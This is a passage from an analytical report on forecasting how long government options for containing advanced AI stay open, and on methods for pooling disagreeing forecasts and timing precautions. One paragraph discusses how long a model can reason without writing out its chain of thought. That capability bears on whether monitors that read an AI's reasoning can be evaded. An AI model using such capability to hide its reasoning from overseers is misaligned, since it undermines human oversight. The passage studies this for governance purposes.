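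The biases that AI Impacts found or suspected probably make its survey's date for high-level machine intelligence too late. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected it sooner. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The sample is small, though, and company staff may be too optimistic about their own work.

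AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. The median estimate was five years earlier than in the previous survey, so it could easily have shifted again before anyone read the results. AI Impacts says such forecasts are rough and should prompt closer analysis. It also argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing about the future, and that many informed guesses are often better than a decision-maker's unstated ones.

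Metaculus avoids the delay by updating its dates continuously, but other problems remain. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a financial interest in AI could try to influence prices on prediction markets, especially for questions about the distant future that have few traders. AI companies' leaders have better information than most survey respondents, but they have more to gain from appearing close to a breakthrough. Murphy and colleagues find that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings. Either the leaders' better information or their incentives could explain the gap.

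### A measuring stick that has run out

Many short-term forecasts rely on time horizons measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, tests a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 or 80 percent. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours.

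METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates were already imprecise well below that level because METR had too few long tasks. Its first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. The best models' 80 percent horizons are much shorter than their 50 percent horizons, so forecasters can use the 80 percent horizons for longer.

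The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the tasks and testing system, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These revisions made progress look faster, although the models were the same.

The AI Futures Project used time horizons to date the automated coder, but nobody knows what horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, the group switched most of its weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simple version assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles every d months:

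months left = d × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the uplift today:

| Uplift now | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
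|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average in Anthropic's April staff survey | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of the range METR measured | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of that range | Spring 2030 |

METR thinks its figures understate how much AI helps, because people who expected it to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. But self-reports can greatly overstate the benefit. In an earlier METR trial, described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster.

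Kokotajlo finds it striking that he got about the same date from uplift, time horizons and company revenue. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have favoured their existing views without realising it. Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, so the group's forecasts are not independent. Forecasters who read the same evidence and talk to the same people can all be wrong together, which can reduce the benefit of combining their estimates.

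### Track records

Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived by any definition that experts agree on. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. The predictions also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, whenever people made them. AI Impacts' date only partly fits this pattern. It was 45 years away in 2016, but 18 years away in the latest survey, which is within the suspicious range, as is the expert panel's 2050.

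Forecasts of nearer milestones can be checked, and several of these milestones arrived earlier than forecasters expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

The institute's 2026 panel had a similar experience. When its survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the experts expected in eight months appeared in less than three weeks. One unusually strong model can cause a jump like this, so the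 case shows that the forecast for 2026 was too slow, but not necessarily that forecasts for 2050 are.

Another forecast concerned the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters for containment because some monitoring tools work by reading that reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 expected this time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is imprecise because the model neared the limit of what the available tests can measure, but even the low end of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

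Other forecasts have been too fast. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. By their own grading, the real world has moved at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his AGI date from about 2027 to about 2030. But by April 2026 he had moved his date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

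Metaculus dates have moved both ways too. According to Sarma and colleagues, the forecast for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But they also describe Metaculus dates as only five years away in 2025, which suggests the forecast then slipped by about three years. A government that tied its plans to the latest median would have had to change them repeatedly, though a later date doesn't prove the earlier one wrong, since the event hasn't happened yet.

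*AI 2027* did well on the automation of coding in early 2026 but worse on politics. China hasn't consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and the scenario's largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. How long containment options stay open depends on what governments do as well as what models can do, so a forecaster who is good at predicting benchmarks may still be poor at predicting when an option will close.

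### Direct estimates of a window

Very few people have tried to estimate directly when an option for containing AI will close. In one discussion of compute governance from the GPT-4 era, the estimate was "a decade or two", because by then a home computer might be able to do training that had needed a supercomputer.

The estimate of "a decade or two" is now mainly of historical interest. It has no probability attached, and it treats the window as open until someone trains a dangerous model at home. A cap on training could fail long before that, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips would be enough to defeat it. The illustrative numbers used earlier for such a site give a window of about one to five years. The two estimates are compatible because they describe different events, but a government that remembered only the first would act much too late.

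The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month and could ask about containment directly, starting with the earlier question of when a hidden site of 10,000 H100s could match a 2027 reference model. Panelists could give one answer assuming AI companies keep publishing their strongest models and another assuming they stop. Their answers would still be guesses, but a government wouldn't have to use a forecast about office jobs to estimate when containment options close.

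## Combining estimates that disagree

If the panel answered such a question, its members would give many different dates, and a government would need to combine them. Combining several forecasters' probabilities into one is called pooling. Pooling gives a meaningless answer if the forecasters were answering different questions, so the government should first find out why their dates differ.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

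Forecasters can disagree about the event, the condition, the data, the model or the weight of the evidence.

| They differ on | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The event | One dates the first hidden site that can train a dangerous model, and the other dates the first home computer that can | Ask both about the same event |
| The condition | One assumes that chip production keeps growing, and the other assumes that a treaty freezes it | Ask each for a forecast under both assumptions |
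| The data | Only one has seen the latest estimate of the open-weight lag | Share the estimate and ask again |
| The model | One extends the past fall in training compute, and the other expects AI to speed up research | Pool |
| The weight of evidence | Both know that a satellite search missed four small data centers, but only one thinks that four is enough to draw a conclusion from | Pool |

Pooling estimates is appropriate when forecasters disagree about the model or how to weigh the evidence, because both may be reasonable and neither has a fact that would change the other's mind.

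When forecasters disagree about a condition, an analyst can combine each forecaster's two answers by weighting each answer by the chance of its condition, as in the earlier example of research restrictions. These weights don't measure whose judgement is better. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty that freezes chip production should keep the two answers separate, because it needs to know how much difference the treaty would make.

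### An example with three forecasters

Suppose, for illustration, that three forecasters still disagree after these checks. Each thinks the window has a constant hazard rate, but their median closing times are 2 years (Ana), 5 years (Ben) and 15 years (Cleo). With a constant hazard rate and a median of m years, the chance that the window closes within t years is:

1 − 2^(−t/m)

The table compares their forecasts with three ways of combining them.

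| Window closes within | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Averaged dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29% | 13% | 5% | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| 2 years | 50% | 24% | 9% | 28% | 24% | 17% |
| 5 years | 82% | 50% | 21% | 51% | 52% | 38% |
| 10 years | 97% | 75% | 37% | 70% | 79% | 61% |
| 20 years | 99.9% | 94% | 60% | 85% | 97% | 85% |

Finding out why forecasters disagree can matter more than choosing a method for combining their estimates. If Cleo turned out to be forecasting about home computers while the others were forecasting about hidden sites, leaving her out would raise the linear pool's two-year figure from 28 to 37 percent.

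### The linear pool

The linear pool is the average of the probabilities. For two years, it is (50 + 24 + 9) / 3, or 28 percent.

Averaging the probabilities is exactly right when one of several explanations is true and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true of one city and an 80 percent chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the right answer is 55 percent. A disagreement about whether AI will speed up research is similar, since at most one of the forecasters' models can be right.

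But the linear pool tends to be too uncertain. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof that averaging two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity always gives an uncalibrated one. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the pooled forecast gets wider as the forecasters disagree more.

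Real experts are often overconfident, though, and then the extra width helps. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities whose true values could be checked. Only 26 percent of the experts passed a standard statistical test of whether their ranges fitted the true values. The equally weighted linear pool passed the same test in 47 of the 49 studies.

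The median probability is a simple alternative. It generally beat the mean in the forecasting tournaments that *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses, because a few extreme forecasts affect it less. With three forecasters, however, the median is Ben's forecast, so it would stay at 24 percent even if Ana became almost certain that the window was about to close.

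### The geometric mean of odds

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For closure within two years, Ana's odds are 1, Ben's are 0.32 and Cleo's are 0.097. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.314, which converts back to a probability of 0.314 / 1.314, or 24 percent.

If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean conveniently gives 39 percent whether the update comes before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 41 percent if the update comes first and 43 percent if it comes afterwards, unless the weights on the forecasters change too.

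Tammet and colleagues show that the geometric mean is exactly right for two forecasters who have independent evidence and both overstate its strength by a particular amount. In their simulations, choosing the wrong method made little difference to the score. Using the geometric mean where the linear pool was right lost about 3 percent of the achievable score, and the opposite mistake lost about 4 percent.

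The choice between the geometric mean and the linear pool matters much more when one forecast is extreme. If Cleo lowered her two-year forecast from 9 percent to 0.01 percent, the geometric mean would fall from 24 to 3 percent, but the linear pool would fall only to 25 percent. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero. An extreme forecast should have that much influence only if the forecaster has very strong evidence, and nobody has evidence that strong about a containment window.

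Another mistake is to multiply the odds without taking the root, which in this example also gives 3 percent. That would be right only if the three forecasters had independent evidence and had all started from even odds. AI forecasters share much of their evidence, so multiplying would count the shared evidence several times.

### Why averaging dates hides early risk

The linear pool gives a 28 percent chance of closure within two years. Averaging the medians, as many people would, gives 7.3 years, which implies only a 17 percent chance of closure within two years if the hazard rate is constant.

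The average date depends mostly on the forecasters with long medians, even though most of the early risk comes from those with short ones. Suppose Cleo changes her median from 15 to 30 years. Her two-year forecast falls by only about 4 percentage points, and the linear pool falls from 28 to 26 percent. But the averaged median rises to 12.3 years, and the two-year chance calculated from it falls from 17 to 11 percent. If she decided that the window would never close, there would be no average date, while the linear pool would still give 25 percent.

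Averaging the forecasters' dates at every percentile, not just the median, gives the same result here. Taylor and Meng explain in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) that averaging the percentiles of forecasts with the same basic shape preserves that shape. The three forecasts with constant hazard rates therefore combine into another with a constant hazard rate and a median of 7.3 years.

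Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, show how averaging the ends of experts' ranges can go wrong. If one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. In another of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their linear pool, which averages their probability distributions, was close to 200. Across all their studies, errors from averaging medians were typically 46 percent larger than errors from taking the median of the linear pool.

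Cooke's 2022 paper finds that averaged percentiles failed the test of statistical accuracy in 28 of the 49 studies, while the linear pool failed in two. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, however, finds that averaged percentiles gave better forecasts of US growth and inflation. Professional economists forecasting the same economy may disagree less than the experts in Cooke's studies, which would make averaging their dates or quantities safer.

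Both methods can also produce forecasts that are too uncertain. In an example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the pooled forecast of three equally good forecasters has an average squared error of 2.8, but averaging their percentiles implies an error of 3.5, and the linear pool implies 4.2.

Taylor and Meng find mixed results across fields, and recommend using past data to choose one of the two methods or a compromise between them. Nobody has a set of past containment windows to test the methods on, so the choice has to depend on which mistake would be worse. For a government that needs to know whether it has two years, missing the risk that the window closes early would usually be worse.

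### Weighting by track record

Equal weights don't account for some people forecasting better than others. In Cooke's method, experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers score each expert on whether the true answers fall within the expert's ranges as often as they should, and on how narrow those ranges are. Experts with better scores get more weight.

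Cooke and colleagues tested this method by setting the weights with 80 percent of the questions and checking the results on the rest. The weighted pool had a better combined score than the equally weighted pool in 42 of 49 studies. They also shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that the differences in performance between experts were much larger than chance would produce.

The gain came from narrower ranges, with a modest loss in statistical accuracy. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* found the same trade-off in a study of foodborne disease, where equal weights tended to be more accurate but were much less informative.

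In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used past forecasts to learn weights for pairs of language models. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model, but adding more models didn't consistently help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared human and AI forecasts of how new ventures would perform, and found that every combination did worse than the best single model. These results are a reason to be wary of including weak forecasters. They don't justify trusting only one, because a government wouldn't know in advance which would be best.

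For containment windows, the forecasters would need a track record on related questions, such as how many months open-weight models will lag behind closed ones six months from now. Even a good record on those questions might be little evidence of accuracy about a window 15 years away. The weights can also change the answer more than the pooling method. If Ana, Ben and Cleo get weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the linear pool gives 38 percent for two years. If Ana and Cleo swap weights, it gives 18 percent. A government should start from equal weights and move away from them only as far as the forecasters' records on similar questions justify.

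### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability away from 50 percent, towards 0 or 100. The argument is that each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to take any value. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, so each gives the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads. Two-thirds is the right pooled answer if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the evidence is stronger and the right answer is three-quarters.

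Tammet and colleagues report that two studies from 2014 found that extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than harm, though it can make a particular forecast worse. But the more evidence forecasters share, the smaller the adjustment should be, and sometimes it should go in the opposite direction, as *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows.

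Adjusting a pooled forecast away from 50 percent can also move it in the wrong direction. If it rains on 20 percent of days and the pooled forecast for tomorrow is 30 percent, the forecasters have found evidence that rain is more likely than usual. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) uses this example to argue that the adjustment should move the forecast up, away from the usual rate.

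The same problem arises with the three forecasters. A common way to extremize is to raise the pooled odds to a power, such as 1.5. Starting from the geometric mean of 24 percent, this gives:

0.314^1.5 = 0.176, or a probability of 15 percent

Now suppose that windows of this kind normally have a 10 percent chance of closing within two years, or odds of 0.111. The pooled odds are 2.83 times as high. Raising that ratio to the same power gives 4.75, and multiplying by 0.111 gives odds of 0.528, or a probability of 35 percent.

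The same adjustment can therefore produce 15 or 35 percent, depending on the normal rate. No one knows the normal rate for containment windows, and the forecasters share much of their evidence, so extremizing is hard to justify here.

### Updating when the window stays open

If two years pass and the window is still open, the forecasters who expected it to close sooner should get less weight in the combined estimate. Each forecaster's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the window still being open at that point.

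| Forecaster | Starting weight | Chance they gave of still being open | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 33% | 50% | 23% |
| Ben | 33% | 76% | 35% |
| Cleo | 33% | 91% | 42% |

With these weights, the linear pool gives a 24 percent chance of closure in the next two years, down from 28 percent for the first two. The individual forecasts haven't changed, because a constant hazard rate gives the same chance for every two-year period. Ana keeps a substantial weight because she had given the window a 50 percent chance of lasting this long. If it lasted ten years, her weight would fall to 3 percent.

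Weather forecasters face a similar problem. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) combined two sets of simulations that predict when the first hard freeze of the season will occur in Norway and nearby areas. One of their methods, hazard blending, calculates the pooled chance of a freeze at each date using only the simulations in which it hasn't frozen yet, so a set loses influence as more of its simulations reach their first freeze.

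Some of the simulations stop after 46 days without a freeze. Cunen and colleagues treat these as predicting that a freeze comes later, rather than never. Similarly, if an expert is willing to forecast only five years ahead, someone pooling forecasts of a containment window should count that forecast for those five years and then drop it.

The update is valid only if somebody would have noticed the window closing. Somebody would notice the publication of a model's weights, but might not notice a hidden site becoming able to train a dangerous model. If nobody would have noticed, two years without a reported closing don't favor any forecaster over the others, and each forecaster's weight should stay at one third. The linear pool then gives a 28 percent chance that the window has already closed, and a 45 percent chance that it will have closed by the end of year four.

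Partial monitoring gives a result in between. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of noticing a closure, two years without a sign of one would change the weights to 29, 34 and 37 percent. The chance that the window had already closed unnoticed would be 16 percent. Better monitoring therefore makes the forecast more informative even when inspectors find nothing.

### When a range is better than one number

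Sometimes nobody can defend a particular set of weights. The forecasters may have no relevant track record, and their models may depend on something that has never happened, such as the automation of AI research. This situation is often called deep uncertainty. One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. For the three forecasters, the probability of closure within two years would range from 9 to 50 percent.

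Cooke notes that some researchers oppose combining experts' forecasts unless a policy decision requires it. A range shows how far the experts disagree, which a pooled figure or a median hides. A government that sees wide disagreement might want to do more research first.

The usual reply is that people making decisions need a number anyway. A government must either start building a monitoring system or wait, and each choice implies a view about whether the risk is high enough to justify building it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at 1 percent and against it at 10 percent, but wouldn't bet either way in between. Averaging the two probabilities gives 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2 percent. If that person has to act, they must choose between such figures, even though the bets they would accept don't favour either.

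Tammet and colleagues simulated bets based on conflicting evidence and found that betting on a number inside the range earned more than betting on either end. But this doesn't settle the argument, because their simulation resolved the remaining uncertainty with a fair coin toss, which guaranteed that the midpoint would do best. A government has no similar rule for resolving its uncertainty about AI.

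The reply is also too strong, because a decision needs only enough precision to choose between options. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of closure exceeds 5 percent, all three forecasts justify it and the government doesn't need to pool them. If it is worth taking only above 60 percent, none of them justifies it. The government needs a single number only when its threshold falls within the range of the forecasts. At a threshold of 20 percent, for example, Ana and Ben would act and Cleo would wait. The linear pool and the geometric mean would both justify acting, but averaging the dates would justify waiting.

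A range has its own weaknesses. It depends heavily on whom the government asks, since adding one forecaster with a median of 50 years would lower the bottom of the range from 9 to 3 percent. It can also fail to reflect new evidence. If the window were visibly still open after two years, Ana's forecast would be less credible. But she would still give a 50 percent chance of closure in the next two years and Cleo would still give 9 percent, so the range would not change. A government that uses a range should therefore also track how much weight each forecaster has earned.

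## Choosing when to act and what should change the date

A pooled forecast gives the chance that a containment window will have closed by any given date. To turn it into a deadline, a government also has to decide how much risk of being too late it will tolerate. The rule is then:

latest start = date by which the chance of closure reaches the tolerated risk − lead time

Suppose a government needs 1.5 years to prepare its option and tolerates a 20 percent chance that the window closes before the option is ready. The table applies the rule to the forecasts of Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose median closing times are 2, 5 and 15 years, and to three ways of combining them.

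| Forecast | Chance of closure reaches 20% after | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 years | 10 months ago |
| Ben | 1.6 years | In 1 month |
| Cleo | 4.8 years | In 3.3 years |
| Linear pool | 1.3 years | 2 months ago |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6 years | In 2 months |
| Averaged medians | 2.4 years | In 10 months |

Under the linear pool, the government is already two months late. If the government averaged the medians instead, it would think it had ten months left. But under the linear pool, the risk of being too late would rise to 31 percent if it waited those ten months.

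Starting is still worthwhile after the deadline has passed. Under the linear pool, if the government started today, it would have a 78 percent chance of being ready in time, slightly below the 80 percent it wanted.

The tolerated risk affects the deadline as much as the forecasts do. Under the linear pool, a government that tolerated only a 10 percent risk should have started 11 months ago. One that tolerated 30 percent could wait almost 9 months, and one that tolerated 50 percent could wait more than 3 years. Forecasters can't choose the level of risk to tolerate for the government, because it depends on what preparation costs and how much the option is worth.

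### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that preparing an option costs 1, and that the government has a 5 percent chance of needing it. If using it would then bring a net gain of 400, having the option is worth 5 percent of 400, or 20. Leaving the lead time aside, a year's delay loses the share of that value equal to the chance that the window closes during the year:

| Forecaster | Chance of closure within a year | Value lost |
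|---|---|---|
| Ana | 29% | 5.9 |
| Ben | 13% | 2.6 |
| Cleo | 4.5% | 0.9 |

Waiting can save at most the cost of preparation, which is 1. Ana and Ben would therefore start now, and only Cleo would wait.

Even Cleo's case for waiting is weak. If she would learn within the year whether the government needs the option, she would have a 95 percent chance of avoiding the expense. That would save 0.95 on average, just above the 0.90 she expects to lose by waiting. If she would learn nothing, she would only postpone the expense, saving at most a year's interest on it. A two-year delay would lose 1.8 in total and save no more than 1.

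Before trying to settle a disagreement between forecasters, a government should find out whether it affects the decision. All three forecasters would start now if the option were worth more than about 22 times the cost of preparing it, and all three would wait if it were worth less than 3.4 times that cost. Between those values the disagreement matters, but one mistake may be much worse than the other. In this example, following Cleo when Ana is right loses 4.9 after allowing for the saving. Following Ana when Cleo is right loses at most 0.1, so avoiding that mistake hardly justifies another round of forecasting.

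### When waiting has value

Cleo's reason for waiting is that she might learn something. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open for this reason. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about the severity of environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an activity.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument with a piece of land that a planner can develop now, develop later or preserve. Nobody can undo the development, but the planner will learn the future benefits of each choice before the second period. Suppose that in the second period development will be worth 10, and preservation will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. On average preservation is worth only 8, so a planner who goes by averages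 would develop. A planner who waits can preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 16 and develop it otherwise, which is worth 13 on average. The option value is the difference:

average of the best choices − best of the average choices = 13 − 10 = 3

Developing now is therefore worthwhile only if it brings more than 3 in extra benefits during the first period.

Dixit and Pindyck developed a similar theory for a company deciding whether to build a factory. The company can't recover its money once it has built the factory, so it may do better to wait and see whether the price of its product rises. Fisher shows that the two theories are formally equivalent, although Traeger, in *What's the Option?*, explains how their measures of option value differ.

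Letting untracked chips spread is like developing the land: it is hard to reverse, so uncertainty favours acting early to prevent it. But paying for a monitoring system is like building the factory, so uncertainty also favours waiting. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) finds the same conflict in pollution policy. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis overstates the case for adopting a policy if it ignores that the government can't recover its spending, and understates the case if it ignores that the damage can't be repaired.

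Pindyck's model shows how large the first effect can be. In it, the harm from pollution fluctuates unpredictably, and a government should act only when the harm is γ / (γ − 1) times the level that ordinary analysis would require. If the harm has no upward or downward trend:

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r / σ²)

Here r is the yearly discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates in a year. With a discount rate of 4 percent and fluctuations of 20 percent, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as large as ordinary analysis requires.

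The government in Pindyck's model can adopt its policy at any time, but a containment option can expire. Adding the yearly hazard rate to r in the formula accounts for this and makes waiting less attractive. The multiple falls from 2 to 1.6 with Cleo's hazard rate, 1.4 with Ben's and 1.3 with Ana's. If an option is worth 20 times its cost, that ratio is far above all three multiples. Even Cleo would start at once, because a value that fluctuates gradually is very unlikely to fall from 20 times the cost to below the cost in a year, so she would learn little by waiting.

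Fisher and the OECD's *Quasi-option value* both conclude that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. This strengthens Barnett's case for acting early. If he is right that no reliable indicator precedes a point of no return, decision-makers who wait a year would learn little about how soon the window will close. They could still learn a lot about how dangerous AI is, and that is the better argument for delay.

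### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Some governments won't want to rely on any of these forecasts. Minimax regret is a rule that needs no probabilities. A plan's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best plan for the situation, and the rule picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that preparation costs 3 instead of 1, and that a year's wait would save all of it:

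| Plan | Regret if Ana is right | If Ben is right | If Cleo is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wait a year | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

The rule favours starting now. But a government that trusted Cleo most and gave the three forecasters weights of 10, 30 and 60 percent would expect a year's delay to lose only 1.9, so it would wait.

Minimax regret ignores the weights on the forecasts, so a single extreme forecast can change the decision. If a fourth forecaster gave the window a median of six months, the rule would favour starting now even if preparation cost almost 8, however little weight that forecast had.

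Robust decision making starts from the plan instead of the forecast. Analysts test each plan under many assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it. The table is a small example of this approach and shows the chance that the window is still open when the option is ready.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, ready in 18 months | 59% | 81% | 93% |
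| Start in a year, ready 18 months later | 42% | 71% | 89% |
| Start now, ready in 6 months | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| Start in a year, ready 6 months later | 59% | 81% | 93% |

If the government wants at least an 80 percent chance of being ready, the first plan falls short only if Ana is right, and the third is good enough whoever is right. The government could therefore stop arguing about the forecasts and find out how much it would cost to cut the lead time by a year, perhaps by passing the necessary laws or training inspectors in advance.

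The three methods can give the same government different answers. With most of the weight on Cleo and a preparation cost of 3, expected value favours waiting if the year is likely to show whether the option is needed. Minimax regret favours starting, and robust decision making favours a faster plan. Expected value makes the best use of good probabilities, but for containment windows the probabilities are little better than guesses. Testing the plan is more useful in that case, because a shorter lead time helps under every forecast.

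### Preparing an option is different from using it

All these examples concern preparation. Suppose that using the option costs 100 and prevents a harm of 500, for the net gain of 400 assumed earlier. Preparing it at a cost of 1 is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 1 in 400, or 0.25 percent. Using it is worthwhile only if the chance of the harm is above 100 in 500, or 20 percent. Evidence much too weak to justify shutting anything down can therefore be strong enough to justify preparing to do so.

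Barnett's recommendations are mostly of the first kind. Governments would:

- find existing stocks of AI chips, and require new chips to report their location;
- encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips;
- use export controls to keep chip production concentrated;
- pay for research on monitoring that could withstand attacks by a state;
- make developers report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware;
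- exchange information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centers.

None of these measures would stop anyone from developing AI. Barnett says they would impose relatively small costs today, but he doesn't estimate those costs. A small company that wanted its own chips would lose more than a large cloud provider. He concedes that the measures are less useful to a government that would accept much lower assurance, such as one that plans to rely on legal liability.

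Carlsmith, who wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also favours this kind of preparation, which he calls "building the brakes". He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. He rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety research to campaign for restraint.

He also argues for preparing early and in public, because credible preparation for a joint agreement could make restraint more likely. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, your country has a strong reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may be more than victory is worth. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. In Gan's model,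 by contrast, a country without monitoring gains from advancing whatever its rival does, so preparation would have to include monitoring to make restraint more likely.

### Objections to acting early

False alarms are a much bigger problem for using an option than for preparing one. If a warning system gives a false alarm in one year out of ten, the chance of at least one over five years is 41 percent. Officials who respond to a false alarm by preparing an option waste 1. If they use the option, they waste 100, and people may ignore the next warning. Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rate would cut false alarms to one year in a hundred. If the check took three months, the option would lose 8 percent of its value by Ana's forecast and 1 percent by Cleo's.

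Restraint can also provoke a backlash. Carlsmith worries that badly judged efforts could polarise people without making anyone safer. He expects political will to change as AI affects more people's lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates, which is a reason to leave the most disruptive measures until later. Barnett expects people to become more dependent on AI, which would make restraint harder to win support for. Since nobody knows which change will happen faster, a government could allow for both by starting with measures that few voters would notice, such as research on monitoring. A chip registry or resident inspectors, however, could become controversial well before anyone imposed a cap.

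Another objection to pausing is that capability can build up during the pause and then jump suddenly when it ends. Forethought worried that under Plan A, years of added chips would make the race much faster if the agreement collapsed. Preparing without pausing doesn't cause this, because development continues. Carlsmith would reduce the danger during restraint by letting developers advance in steps, each requiring approval. This is easier within one country than between rivals, because the approving body would need to see secrets that neither rival wants the other to have.

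Delay also postpones any benefits of advanced AI. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 percent a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of restraint is worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the threshold is about 1 percentage point.

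Suppose that safety research during a pause lowers the risk from AI by 3 percentage points in the first year, then by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 in the next four. A government that used the 0.75 percent figure would end the pause after three years, while one that used the 0.1 percent figure would continue past the fifth. Carlsmith thinks that at least the first few years would easily pass the test. He also criticises advocates who would continue a pause until someone proved that AI was safe, because a low remaining risk may be falling too slowly to justify further delay.

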